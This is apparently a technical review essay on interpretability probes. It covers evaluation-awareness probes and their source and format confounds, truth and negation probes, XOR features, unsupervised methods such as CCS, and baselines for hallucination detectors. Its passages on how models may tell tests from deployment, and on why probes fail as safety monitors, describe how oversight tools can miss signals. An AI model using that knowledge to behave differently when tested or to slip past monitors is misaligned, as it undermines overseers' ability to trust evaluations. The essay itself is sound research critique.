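She recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and trained logistic regression probes at ten layers between 8 and 31. The standard probe learned only from the usual comparison, benchmark-format evaluations against casual deployment prompts. She then applied it to the two mismatched cells, which it had not seen in training. The crossed probe learned from all four cells pooled, with 20% of the prompts held back for testing. At layer 24, the probes classified these shares of each cell as evaluations:

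| Probe | Benchmark-format evaluations | Casual evaluations | Casual deployment | Benchmark-format deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe behaves almost exactly like a format rule. It calls nearly everything in benchmark format an evaluation and nothing else. The choice of layer hardly matters, because the error on benchmark-format deployment prompts stays between 94.3% and 94.6% at all the layers for which Devbunova gives figures. For the crossed probe, the same error ranges from 4.8% to 7.2%. (The values 4.8%, 6.0% and 7.2% are what four, five and six mistakes in 83 prompts would give, so the differences between layers may come down to a prompt or two.)

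Benchmark items also tend to be more formal than chat messages, so Devbunova checked whether tone could explain the result. She had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the chat messages in an impersonal, academic tone without adding any benchmark structure, and the share classified as evaluations stayed at about 0%. With both the academic tone and a benchmark template, the share was 88–91%, slightly below the figure for benchmark rewrites in a conversational tone. The template therefore explains the result better than tone does. The control also suggests that the standard probe wasn't reacting to DeepSeek-V3's writing style, a possibility she doesn't raise, because the same model wrote the academic versions and almost none of them were classified as evaluations.

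This is strong evidence that balancing the training set changes what a probe learns. The model and the type of classifier stayed the same, but changing the training prompts turned a probe that followed format into one that mostly ignored it. It also gives good reason to distrust high scores from the standard comparison, where Devbunova found that probes easily reach nearly 100% by using format.

### Source still predicts context

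She goes further, though, and concludes that the crossed probe has learned the underlying concept of evaluation. The published design doesn't support that conclusion, because the source of the prompts is still perfectly confounded with the label. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation cell does. A classifier that recognised ShareGPT material, original or rewritten, would label every prompt correctly without any information about testing.

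The probe doesn't need a property that all ShareGPT material shares, because each cell has its own origin and probably its own recognisable style. Exam writers produced the benchmark-format evaluations, while DeepSeek-V3 produced the benchmark-format deployment prompts. The casual evaluations are lines of dialogue, and the casual deployment prompts are requests to an assistant. A linear probe could sort all four cells correctly by giving positive weight to a feature of exam writing and a feature of spoken dialogue.

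Some measurements from a later study show how easily this could happen. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's prompts and ran them through Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, they measured how active certain features were on each set of prompts. Here are two of those features, along with a sum that adds 0.3 times feature 547 to feature 15800 (the sum and the weight of 0.3 are chosen here for illustration):

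| Prompts | Feature 15800 | Feature 547 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format evaluations | 12.3 | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| Casual evaluations | 0.04 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Casual deployment | 1.0 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| Benchmark-format deployment | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Casual deployment, academic tone | 1.1 | 46.6 | 15.1 |

Any cut-off between 5.1 and 12.8 puts the averages of the four training cells on the correct side. But neither feature tracks context, since feature 15800 barely activates on casual evaluations and feature 547 barely activates on benchmark-format ones. The rule fails on the academic-tone prompts, which are deployment prompts but get the highest score of all. The table therefore shows that a weighted sum can fit all four cells and still be wrong about a fifth set of prompts from the same original source. It doesn't show what Devbunova's probe learned, because these are averages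 from a different and much smaller model, and Nayan and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

Her test couldn't have detected such a rule. The held-back 20% comes from the same four collections as the training prompts, so anything that identifies a collection works just as well in the test. A random split could also put a chat message in the training set and its benchmark rewrite in the test set. Both are deployment prompts, so a probe that had memorised the topic would classify the rewrite correctly. The two figures people are most likely to compare, 94.5% and 7.2%, come from tests of different difficulty. The standard probe was tested on a kind of prompt missing from its training set, while the crossed probe had trained on other prompts of the same kind. Length still partly predicts the label in the pooled set, so it is another possible cue.

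The casual evaluations are a particular worry because, although MuTual as a whole is a test, the opening line of a dialogue contains no problem to solve on its own. Devbunova describes the cell as a proxy, and it's hard to see what would mark such a line as an evaluation apart from its resemblance to other MuTual lines. A score of 100% on this cell is therefore less reassuring than a lower score on more obvious tests would be.

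One of Devbunova's own additional checks also suggests this. She applied both probes to AdvBench and HarmBench, collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a model refuses. These evaluations have free-form wording and come from sources that neither probe had seen. Both probes classified all 920 prompts as deployment, even though the crossed probe had recognised every casual evaluation from MuTual. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The crossed probe's failure also matters because this check is the closest the study comes to a test on new sources.

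A more charitable explanation is that the model may not represent a harmful request as a test, which would leave nothing for a probe to find. Another is that Devbunova defines evaluation as testing capabilities, and a refusal test arguably measures something else. But she notes that Nguyen and colleagues' probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks as evaluations without having been trained on them. How a probe classifies a new source evidently depends a good deal on the sources it was trained on.

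### What several sources per cell would show

A replication could separate context from source by drawing the prompts in every cell from several sources. Casual deployment prompts could come from both ShareGPT and WildChat, another set of real conversations. Deployment prompts in benchmark format could come from real users who pasted in their homework, which would avoid the rewriter. Casual evaluations could include safety benchmarks and MMLU questions reworded as ordinary messages. A researcher would then leave out one source at a time, train the probe on the others, and report its score on the one left out.

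If the probe classified held-out sources nearly as well as familiar ones, recognition of particular collections could not explain its success, though properties common to most tests, such as having one correct answer, still could. If it scored close to 100% on familiar sources but fell to chance on held-out ones, the original result was mostly source recognition. A mixed result is perhaps more likely. For example, the probe might transfer between benchmark-format sources but not between casual ones, and an average over all cells would hide that. The number of sources matters more here than the number of prompts. With three sources per cell, the estimate for casual evaluations rests on three held-out scores, even if each source supplies a thousand prompts.

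Two smaller tests would need almost no new material. The researcher could have DeepSeek-V3 rewrite genuine MMLU questions while keeping their format. If the crossed probe started classifying the rewritten questions as deployment prompts, it would be relying on the rewriter's style. The researcher could also reword MMLU questions as casual messages, which would give the probe casual evaluation prompts that don't come from MuTual.

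Matched pairs are another way to remove the source confound from the training set. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses pairs of prompts that share a base task, so the task's origin can't predict the label. It then tests the probe on four separate datasets: WildChat, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MASK. Source may still correlate with context in those test sets, but the probe can't have learned that correlation from its training pairs.

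Nayan and colleagues trained probes on separate contrastive pairs and tested them on Devbunova's crossed prompts, using ten models from Google's Gemma family. At the best layer of each model, AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75. The average over all layers was 0.46 to 0.60, so the best-layer scores are probably high partly because they were picked as the highest of many. The models and the type of probe differ from Devbunova's, so the comparison with her near-perfect results is rough. Still, it suggests that the signal that carries over from other training data is much weaker than the signal a probe can find when it trains on the same four collections.

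They also asked models directly whether they were looking at an evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, reached an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts and 0.491 on the crossed prompts, which is no better than guessing. It was over 90% accurate on benchmark-format evaluations and close to 0% accurate on benchmark-format deployment prompts, so its answers followed format, as the standard probe's did. Its activations may still contain information about context, but its answers don't support the crossed probe's result. Nayan and colleagues describe the earlier study as recovering a genuine context signal, which is more than its design can establish.

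### Truth and negation

Researchers studying truth probes met a similar problem three years earlier and tested the remedy more thoroughly. Early probes learned from statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They did well on similar statements but failed on ones with "not" inserted. To study the problem, Marks and Tegmark built a set of true and false statements about city locations and a second set negating each one.

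They suspected that a probe trained only on the affirmative statements might pick up how often words such as "Paris" and "France" occur together. This association goes with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones, because "The city of Paris is not in France" mentions a familiar pair and is false. The probability a model assigns to the text shows the same reversal. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, it was 0.95 and −0.89.

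Training on both sets crosses truth with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). Association then becomes a poor predictor of truth, because it goes with truth in half of the examples and with falsehood in the other half. Marks and Tegmark found that the combined set improved average accuracy on other datasets. Most of the gain came from the negated Spanish statements, so it might show only that a probe needs to see the word "not" in training. Their second pair of sets provides stronger evidence. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to "x is larger than y" statements also improved accuracy on other datasets, even though those datasets look nothing like number comparisons.

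Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out why the affirmative-only probes fail. They approximate the activations for a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector $t_P$ is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

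The failure follows from a few lines of algebra. With affirmative statements only, the difference between the class means is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a probe based on class means mixes the two directions. Among negated statements, true and false differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. How well the affirmative probe separates them therefore depends on

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

When $t_G$ and $t_P$ have the same length, the result is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. When $t_P$ is longer, the result is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the $t_P$ terms cancel in the class means, and the difference between the means is $2t_G$. Crossing had the same effect on the format channel.

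Bürger and colleagues tested this with six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals. They trained on equal numbers of statements from five topics, in affirmative and negated form, and tested on the sixth. Their own method, which estimates the truth and polarity directions separately, averaged 93.9% accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression on the same balanced data averaged 94.6%. Balanced training data therefore seems to have been enough for new topics, and the special method did not improve accuracy.

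The crossed evaluation-awareness probe still hasn't been tested on a held-out topic. Results from Bürger and colleagues show why that test is needed. After they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics. They infer that some features correlate with truth only within a single topic. Mixing topics dilutes these features, though it doesn't make them independent of the label. A feature that separates true from false in one topic out of six adds only a sixth as much to the overall difference between class means as it would if that topic were the only one.

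Later work has narrowed the conclusion about polarity. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they almost always scored false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes generalised well to negated statements.

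The algebra fits this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen for a closely related model, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. Choosing a later layer can therefore achieve part of what balancing does, at least for polarity and simple facts, though a researcher would need some negated statements to tell which layers are late enough.

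How well probes generalise also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements from the same six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes generalised on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard, and they read each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so the mixed result may be due as much to the layer as to the model. Even so, crossing truth with polarity seems to matter less for stronger models than the first studies suggested.

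Topic and task have proved harder to deal with than negation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes trained on one task generally fail on others, which is evidence against a single truth direction that any well-built training set would reveal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found similar failures between some domains, but a probe trained on all their domains together performed well on each. They conclude that models contain both general and narrow truth directions, and that a probe trained on one domain can miss the general one.

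## The case against relying on balance: some correlations always remain

The crossed evaluation-awareness set removed the correlation between format and label but left source perfectly correlated with the label. Critics of balancing argue that text has so many properties that removing one correlation will always leave others, and that a classifier needs only one to predict the label. Researchers first developed this argument for classifiers that read text directly. Probes have an additional problem, because activations can hold combinations of features, including features that never vary in the training set.

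### Every word under suspicion

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from a strict premise. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, no single feature of the input should carry information about the label. With two labels, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

where a feature is typically the presence of a word. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but it also turns up in negated and sarcastic sentences, and a competent reader judges the sentence as a whole. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word is useful if the goal is just to sort reviews. They call it spurious because it lets a classifier succeed without understanding the review.

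Dataset authors introduce such correlations without meaning to. To model this, Gardner and colleagues imagine an author who draws from an unbiased supply of examples. Whenever "amazing" appears in a negative example, the author rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the accepted examples with the word, the share of positive ones is then

$$\frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If the author rejects one in ten, the share rises from 50% to 52.6%. More data from the same author won't bring it back to 50%, but it does make the deviation easier to detect. With $n$ occurrences of a word, a deviation is statistically significant once the share passes $0.5 + z/(2\sqrt{n})$, where $z$ sets how strict the test is. At $z = 5$, which is about right for testing 28,000 words at once, a share of 52.6% becomes significant after roughly 9,000 occurrences. The paper's claim that datasets deviate more as they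 grow is therefore about how many correlations are detectable, since the bias stays the same size.

Correlations this small can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues studied SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found that ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near" predict the label. They then gave a model fine-tuned on SNLI only single words as input. For the 50 words most strongly associated with a label, the model gave that label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability than for the 50 words least associated with it. On a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so these figures don't show how many full sentences the model gets wrong.

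Under strong independence assumptions, editing texts removes correlations between individual words and labels if the edits change the label about half the time. Edits to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, changed the answer close to half the time, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted it. Edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals.

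The two members of a matched pair for a probe always have opposite labels. If both stay in the training set, every word they share occurs once under each label, so it can't predict the label. Only the words that differ between them still can, as the negations did in the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues.

### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the premise and argue that it leads much further. If single words are suspect because context can change their meaning, pairs of words are suspect for the same reason. They illustrate this with a tiny dataset for classifying sentiment:

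| Split | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Train | very good | positive |
| Train | very bad | negative |
| Train | not good | negative |
| Train | not bad | positive |
| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

Each of the four words ("very", "not", "good" and "bad") occurs twice in training, once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier that adds up one weight per word can't fit these examples, because the four weights would have to add up to a positive number to get "very good" and "not bad" right, and to a negative number to get "very bad" and "not good" right.

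A model that can use pairs of words could learn what "not" means or memorise the four phrases, and either would give perfect training accuracy. A model that memorises the phrases gets "not very good" wrong, because that phrase contains "very good", and has to guess on "good", which contains none of the memorised pairs. Balancing the pairs would remove this shortcut, but expressions of three or more words could cause the same problem.

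Balancing larger and larger combinations eventually removes the task itself. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with exclusive or (XOR), a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true:

| Inputs | Original label | Label of the added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original four examples are balanced on each input alone, but a model can still learn the function from the combinations. Balancing the combinations too requires adding each pair of inputs again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens in text if the builder balances every combination up to the length of the longest document, because every document then appears under both labels. A probe couldn't separate the labels either, since identical texts produce identical activations.

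Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing can remove the shortcuts and still leave the task learnable. The question is easier for a probe than for a general test of language understanding, because crossing context with format balances only a short list of named confounds and preserves information about context. Their concern that balancing removes too much applies only when the researcher balances features that make up the target. If every word that could mark a prompt as a test occurs equally often under both labels, there may be little left for the model to recognise. Their concern that balancing removes too little applies to any probe whose training data is balanced on a finite list of confounds. Drawing each cell from several sources helps in the same way as adding annotators does in Gardner and colleagues' model, where individual habits average out but shared habits remain.

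### Correlations worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that even perfect balance would be undesirable, because it would stop a model from learning useful defaults. They note that a system asked in 2022 to name the US president, with no further context, should answer Joe Biden, although the right answer would be different for 2019 or for an episode of *The West Wing*. Similarly, an elephant is normally taller than a zebra, even if someone could describe an exception. People rely on such defaults because speakers leave most of the context unstated. Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to learn these defaults, except for social stereotypes.

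Whether this objection applies to a probe depends on what the probe is for. If exam-style prompts are mostly tests, a monitor meant to classify each prompt as accurately as possible should use the format. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model represents anything about testing beyond the format has to remove the correlation between format and testing from the training set, however reliable it is in the world.

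They would prefer datasets with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They gave a fine-tuned sentiment classifier a sentence whose writer was greatly surprised that a film wasn't what they expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise". Logistic regression probes have the same weakness because they score every input, even those that contain no evidence about the target.

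Schwartz and Stanovsky say that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization, despite their paper's subtitle, "The Lost Battle Against Spurious Correlations". Gardner and colleagues found supporting evidence in SNLI. Examples that an earlier method had selected as ambiguous contained far fewer predictive words than a random subset of the same size, and models trained on such examples were already known to generalize better. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument does imply, however, that one cannot assume a balanced set is free of shortcuts.

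### A feature that never varies

A probe can also go wrong because of a property that is the same in every training example and so doesn't predict the label there. Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, raised this problem in 2024 after finding that a language model's activations often contain the XOR of two features as well as the features themselves.

Suppose all 1,000 prompts in the running example are in English, and the researcher later applies the probe to German ones. Let $a$ be +1 for an evaluation and −1 for a deployment prompt, and let $b$ be +1 for German and −1 for English. The XOR is +1 when exactly one of the two is +1:

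| Prompt | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ XOR $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English evaluation | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| English deployment | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| German evaluation | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| German deployment | −1 | +1 | +1 |

In the English rows, the XOR column is identical to the $a$ column, so a probe trained only on English prompts can't distinguish the two. If they have separate channels in the activations, the probe will use both. With equally strong channels and equal noise, the class means differ by 2 in the $a$ and XOR channels and by 0 in the $b$ channel, so the weights on ($a$, $b$, XOR) are proportional to (1, 0, 1). On German prompts, the XOR channel has the opposite sign from $a$, so the two contributions cancel, leaving only noise, and accuracy falls to 50%.

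The usual checks would not detect this. Language doesn't vary in the training set, so the label is statistically independent of it and the set counts as balanced on language.

Crossing language with context solves the problem. If half of each class is in German, the XOR channel is +1 for half of the evaluation prompts and half of the deployment prompts, and −1 for the rest. The class means no longer differ in that channel, and the weights become (1, 0, 0).

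The split within each class has to be even, which is a stronger condition than independence. The set with 400 prompts in benchmark format and 100 in casual wording under each label counted as balanced on format. But if the activations contain the XOR of context and format, the class means on that channel still differ by 1.2. With noise of variance 1, the discriminant gives this channel a weight of about 0.73, relative to 2 on the target channel, with a sign that depends on which format is more common. The resulting probe is 90% accurate on benchmark-format prompts and 72% accurate on casual ones. With equal numbers of both formats under each label, it would be 84% accurate on both.

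How much damage the XOR does depends on the strength of its channel. If the XOR channel is $s$ times as strong as the $a$ channel, the English-only probe gives it a weight of $s$, and the average score on German prompts shrinks by a factor of $1 - s^2$. With the same noise as before, the accuracies are:

| Strength of the XOR channel | Accuracy on English prompts | Accuracy on German prompts |
|---|---|---|
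| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% |

With a quarter of the noise, a probe with an XOR channel of strength 0.5 would still be more than 99% accurate on German prompts. A weak XOR channel can therefore be present without noticeably reducing accuracy.

But weak channels can add up. Suppose the training set holds 16 features constant, and each has its own XOR channel with a strength of 0.25. If all 16 change at once when the researcher applies the probe, their combined effect exactly cancels the $a$ channel.

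In the worst case, a researcher would have to vary every feature the model represents, since any constant feature could contribute a misleading channel. Fully crossing the target with nine other two-valued features takes 1,024 cells, more than there are prompts in the example. To deal with pairwise XORs, though, each feature only has to split evenly within each class. A researcher could assign each prompt a random language, length and tone, and the class averages of the XOR channels would be close to zero. Random assignment doesn't address features the researcher hasn't thought of, and it leaves some risk from larger combinations, which cancel only approximately.

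### How strong the XOR channels are

Marks tested the idea on LLaMA-2-13B, using the statements about city locations and their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", so the statements varied in three properties: the speaker, whether they contained "not", and whether they were true. Marks trained probes for each property and for their XORs on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. In every case he checked, a probe could read the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly, including the XOR of speaker and negation, for which the model has no obvious use.

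To test whether any large network produces such combinations by chance, Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it learned but keeps many of the weights' overall statistics. A probe on the shuffled model could still read the speaker and the negation, but it read their XOR with no more than 75% accuracy. A probe can reach 75% by answering yes whenever the speaker is Alice or the sentence is negated, which is right for three of the four combinations. The trained model must therefore be doing something that makes the XOR readable, though it needn't have learned to compute XORs specifically. If it represents a speaker slightly differently in negated and affirmative sentences, and does so consistently, a probe can recover the XOR from the difference.

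Probes often still work when a feature that was constant in training changes, which they wouldn't if every XOR were as strong as the features it combines. Marks found that a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements worked less well. The XOR of speaker and negation was also much less prominent than either feature. Negation dominated the first principal component of the activations and the speaker dominated the third, but the XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

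*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network that shows why a probe might favour the basic feature even when the XOR is readable. A probe needs weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 on the summed outputs of the network's four groups of neurons to read a basic feature. It needs weights of 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 on three of the groups to read the XOR. The squared weights for the XOR add up to nearly six times as much. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on squared weights, so a probe that could use either will mostly use the basic feature. A toy network can't show how large this difference is in a language model.

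The work on truth and negation is better evidence because it measured an XOR direction, though not under that name. In Bürger and colleagues' equation, the polarity-sensitive direction carries the product $\tau p$, which is +1 when a statement is both true and affirmative or is neither. This product is the XOR of truth and polarity with its sign reversed. The expression $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, which determines whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones, is the factor $1 - s^2$ in different notation.

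Later measurements on newer models are therefore also relevant here. Poulis and colleagues' layer-by-layer results imply that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, the XOR problem was severe enough to reverse a probe's answers at some layers and nearly absent at others.

Negation is a special case, however, because it reverses the truth of a sentence. Combining polarity with truth is therefore useful to a model, while combining truth with the speaker's name has no similar use. Strong XORs seem most likely where one feature changes the meaning of another. The results for arbitrary pairs, such as speaker and negation, come from a single layer of a model that is now three years old. They show that unused XORs can be readable, but they are weak evidence of how strong such XORs are in current models.

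### Probes without labels

Balancing protects only probes trained on labels. Researchers have tried to train truth probes without labels, because people can't label statements whose truth they don't know, and because a probe trained on human labels might detect what people believe instead of what the model represents as true.

The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two texts that give opposite answers, such as a film review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative". Before training, it normalises the two groups of activations separately, so that the final word alone doesn't distinguish them. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being correct, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

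$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

summed over all questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second when one of them is close to zero. The hope was that few features other than the model's knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can achieve zero loss under contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. The probe assigns probabilities of 1 and 0 to the "yes" and "no" versions of a question when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it's absent. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

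They then tested this by adding a meaningless word to each film-review prompt, "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the other half, so that the word had no connection with the review's sentiment. On activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, three unsupervised methods, including CCS, fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. The other two methods and many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the paper's experiments.

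*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how the added word can still affect a comparison between the two texts of a pair, even though it occurs in both. If the model represents the XOR of the added word and the final "positive" or "negative", the difference between its representations of the two texts changes direction depending on the added word. An unsupervised method tends to pick the direction with the most variation, which can be the one that separates Banana prompts from Shed prompts.

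An even split removes a distractor from a labelled probe, but it makes the distractor as prominent as possible to a method that looks for variation. A distractor that takes the values +1 and −1 has a variance of $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of examples with the value +1. This variance is highest for an even split, where it is 1, and falls to 0.36 for a 90–10 split.

Laurito and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, group similar averages into clusters and normalise the activations within each cluster. The averages contain the added word but, ideally, nothing about which answer is correct, so the procedure should remove the distractor without removing the knowledge. Nobody has to name the distractor in advance. On Mistral-7B, an open model, they got these accuracies for sentiment with random words added:

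| Method | Usual normalisation | Normalisation within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | – |

The correction also improved results on five other models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. But labels helped more than the correction did, since logistic regression, which uses them, reached 0.94 with the distracting words in place.

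Results with more realistic distractors are less clear. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into each prompt, the unsupervised probes on Chinchilla predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. They point out that the probes might instead have detected whether her opinion matched the answer at the end of the text, which would be another XOR. Laurito and colleagues found weaker effects of Alice's opinion on their models. They also couldn't reproduce a subtler experiment in which Alice's examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies. It is well established that unsupervised probes are vulnerable to distractors, but how vulnerable they are depends a lot on the model and the distractor.

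To separate what is true from what people believe, a researcher needs labelled examples of true statements that people think are false and false statements that people think are true. Experts can supply these for common misconceptions, but not for questions that no human can answer. Discarding, weighting or rewriting other examples can't supply the missing ones.

### Balancing for the intended use

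People who rely on balanced sets can reply that a probe's training set needs balance only on confounds that vary where someone will use the probe, or whose link to the label changes there. If every prompt a monitor receives is in English, the XOR of context and language will never reverse. It acts as a second copy of the signal, and in the calculation above it raises accuracy from 84% to 92%. Crossing the training set with German would give up those eight points for protection the monitor doesn't need.

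This reply rebuts much of the case against balancing, at least for a probe used for a narrow task. The researcher only has to list and account for the expected differences between training and use, rather than vary every feature the model represents, which is impossible. The researcher can also test the list directly by checking whether the probe stays accurate on a small set of labelled prompts from the intended setting.

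The list is hard to write when the setting isn't fixed. Benchmark formats change and users find new things to ask for, so a correlation that holds this year may not hold next year. The list is even harder to write for a deception probe, because the most important cases may be ones nobody has observed yet. This defence also doesn't help a researcher who claims that the model registers when it is being tested. If every benchmark-format prompt in deployment were an evaluation, a format detector would make an excellent monitor, but its accuracy would not be evidence that the activations represent anything about testing beyond the format.

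## The case for baselines and statistical adjustment

Researchers cannot list every property that might separate two sets of texts, so some measure how well they can predict the label without looking inside the model, and credit the probe only with its improvement over this baseline. A baseline that uses surface features of the text can catch confounds nobody has named, if it is good enough to detect them. If researchers have recorded a confound for every example, they can also use statistical methods to adjust the activations or the score for it. Both approaches leave the texts unchanged, so they suit collections that are hard to rewrite or extend.

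### A word comparison and 22 detectors

Hussain and Kantarcioglu built their comparison of hallucination detectors around such a baseline. They tested 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other open models, using six datasets of answers labelled sound or hallucinated. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so the input text can reveal the label.

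The baseline is the score that reached 0.98 on HaluEval. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of a reference answer and gives rare words more weight. The table compares it with two supervised probes. SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer. DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce, is a logistic regression on the changes in activations between four upper layers.

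| Collection | Both answers in the prompt? | Text similarity | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Without the baseline, DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval would look like a success. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran DRIFT on freely generated answers, its score fell to 0.62, so most of the original score probably came from the format. SAPLMA scored only 0.54, so a shortcut in the text doesn't guarantee a high probe score. DRIFT averages over the whole answer, while SAPLMA uses only the last token, where the wording may be harder to recover.

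The best evidence for probes in the comparison comes from HaluBench, where both probes averaged 0.88 across the 12 models and beat text similarity by about 0.14. In one of the paper's figures, text similarity scores about 0.50 on the two collections without paired answers, but the 0.77 in the main table fits the gap the paper reports for DRIFT. If 0.77 is right, even HaluBench has a sizeable shortcut.

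In the paper's summary, every method has an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, though the main table also lists one at 0.78 and one at 0.39. A held-out fifth of the collection has about 31 hallucinated answers and 69 sound ones, so guessing would give an AUROC with a standard error of about 0.06. The summary range therefore doesn't rule out a weak real signal, which could easily produce a score of 0.55.

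### Is the comparison fair?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a detector's score as an artifact if it comes within 0.05 of the baseline's. They chose 0.05 because it is larger than the average margin of error in their scores, 0.024. But a fixed threshold is crude because the uncertainty depends on the number of examples and on whether the two methods make the same mistakes. Resampling the examples and recomputing the difference between the two scores each time would account for both.

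The published flags don't always follow the rule. DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval has no flag, although it is only 0.02 from the baseline. A method that uses the difference between average activations for correct and hallucinated answers does have one, although it scored 1.00 on MedHallu against the baseline's 0.71. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had a good reason for that flag, because GPT-4 wrote the pairs with the reference answer in view, but they knew this from how the dataset was made. Under the 0.05 rule alone, the method's 0.29 lead would have counted in its favor.

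The baseline is weak because it computes a single similarity and doesn't learn which words tend to occur in hallucinated answers. But it uses the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use would not have. This seems fair when the prompt also contains the reference, since the probe's activations then come from text that includes it. When the prompt doesn't contain the reference, the baseline has more information than the probe, so a probe that matches the baseline isn't necessarily redundant.
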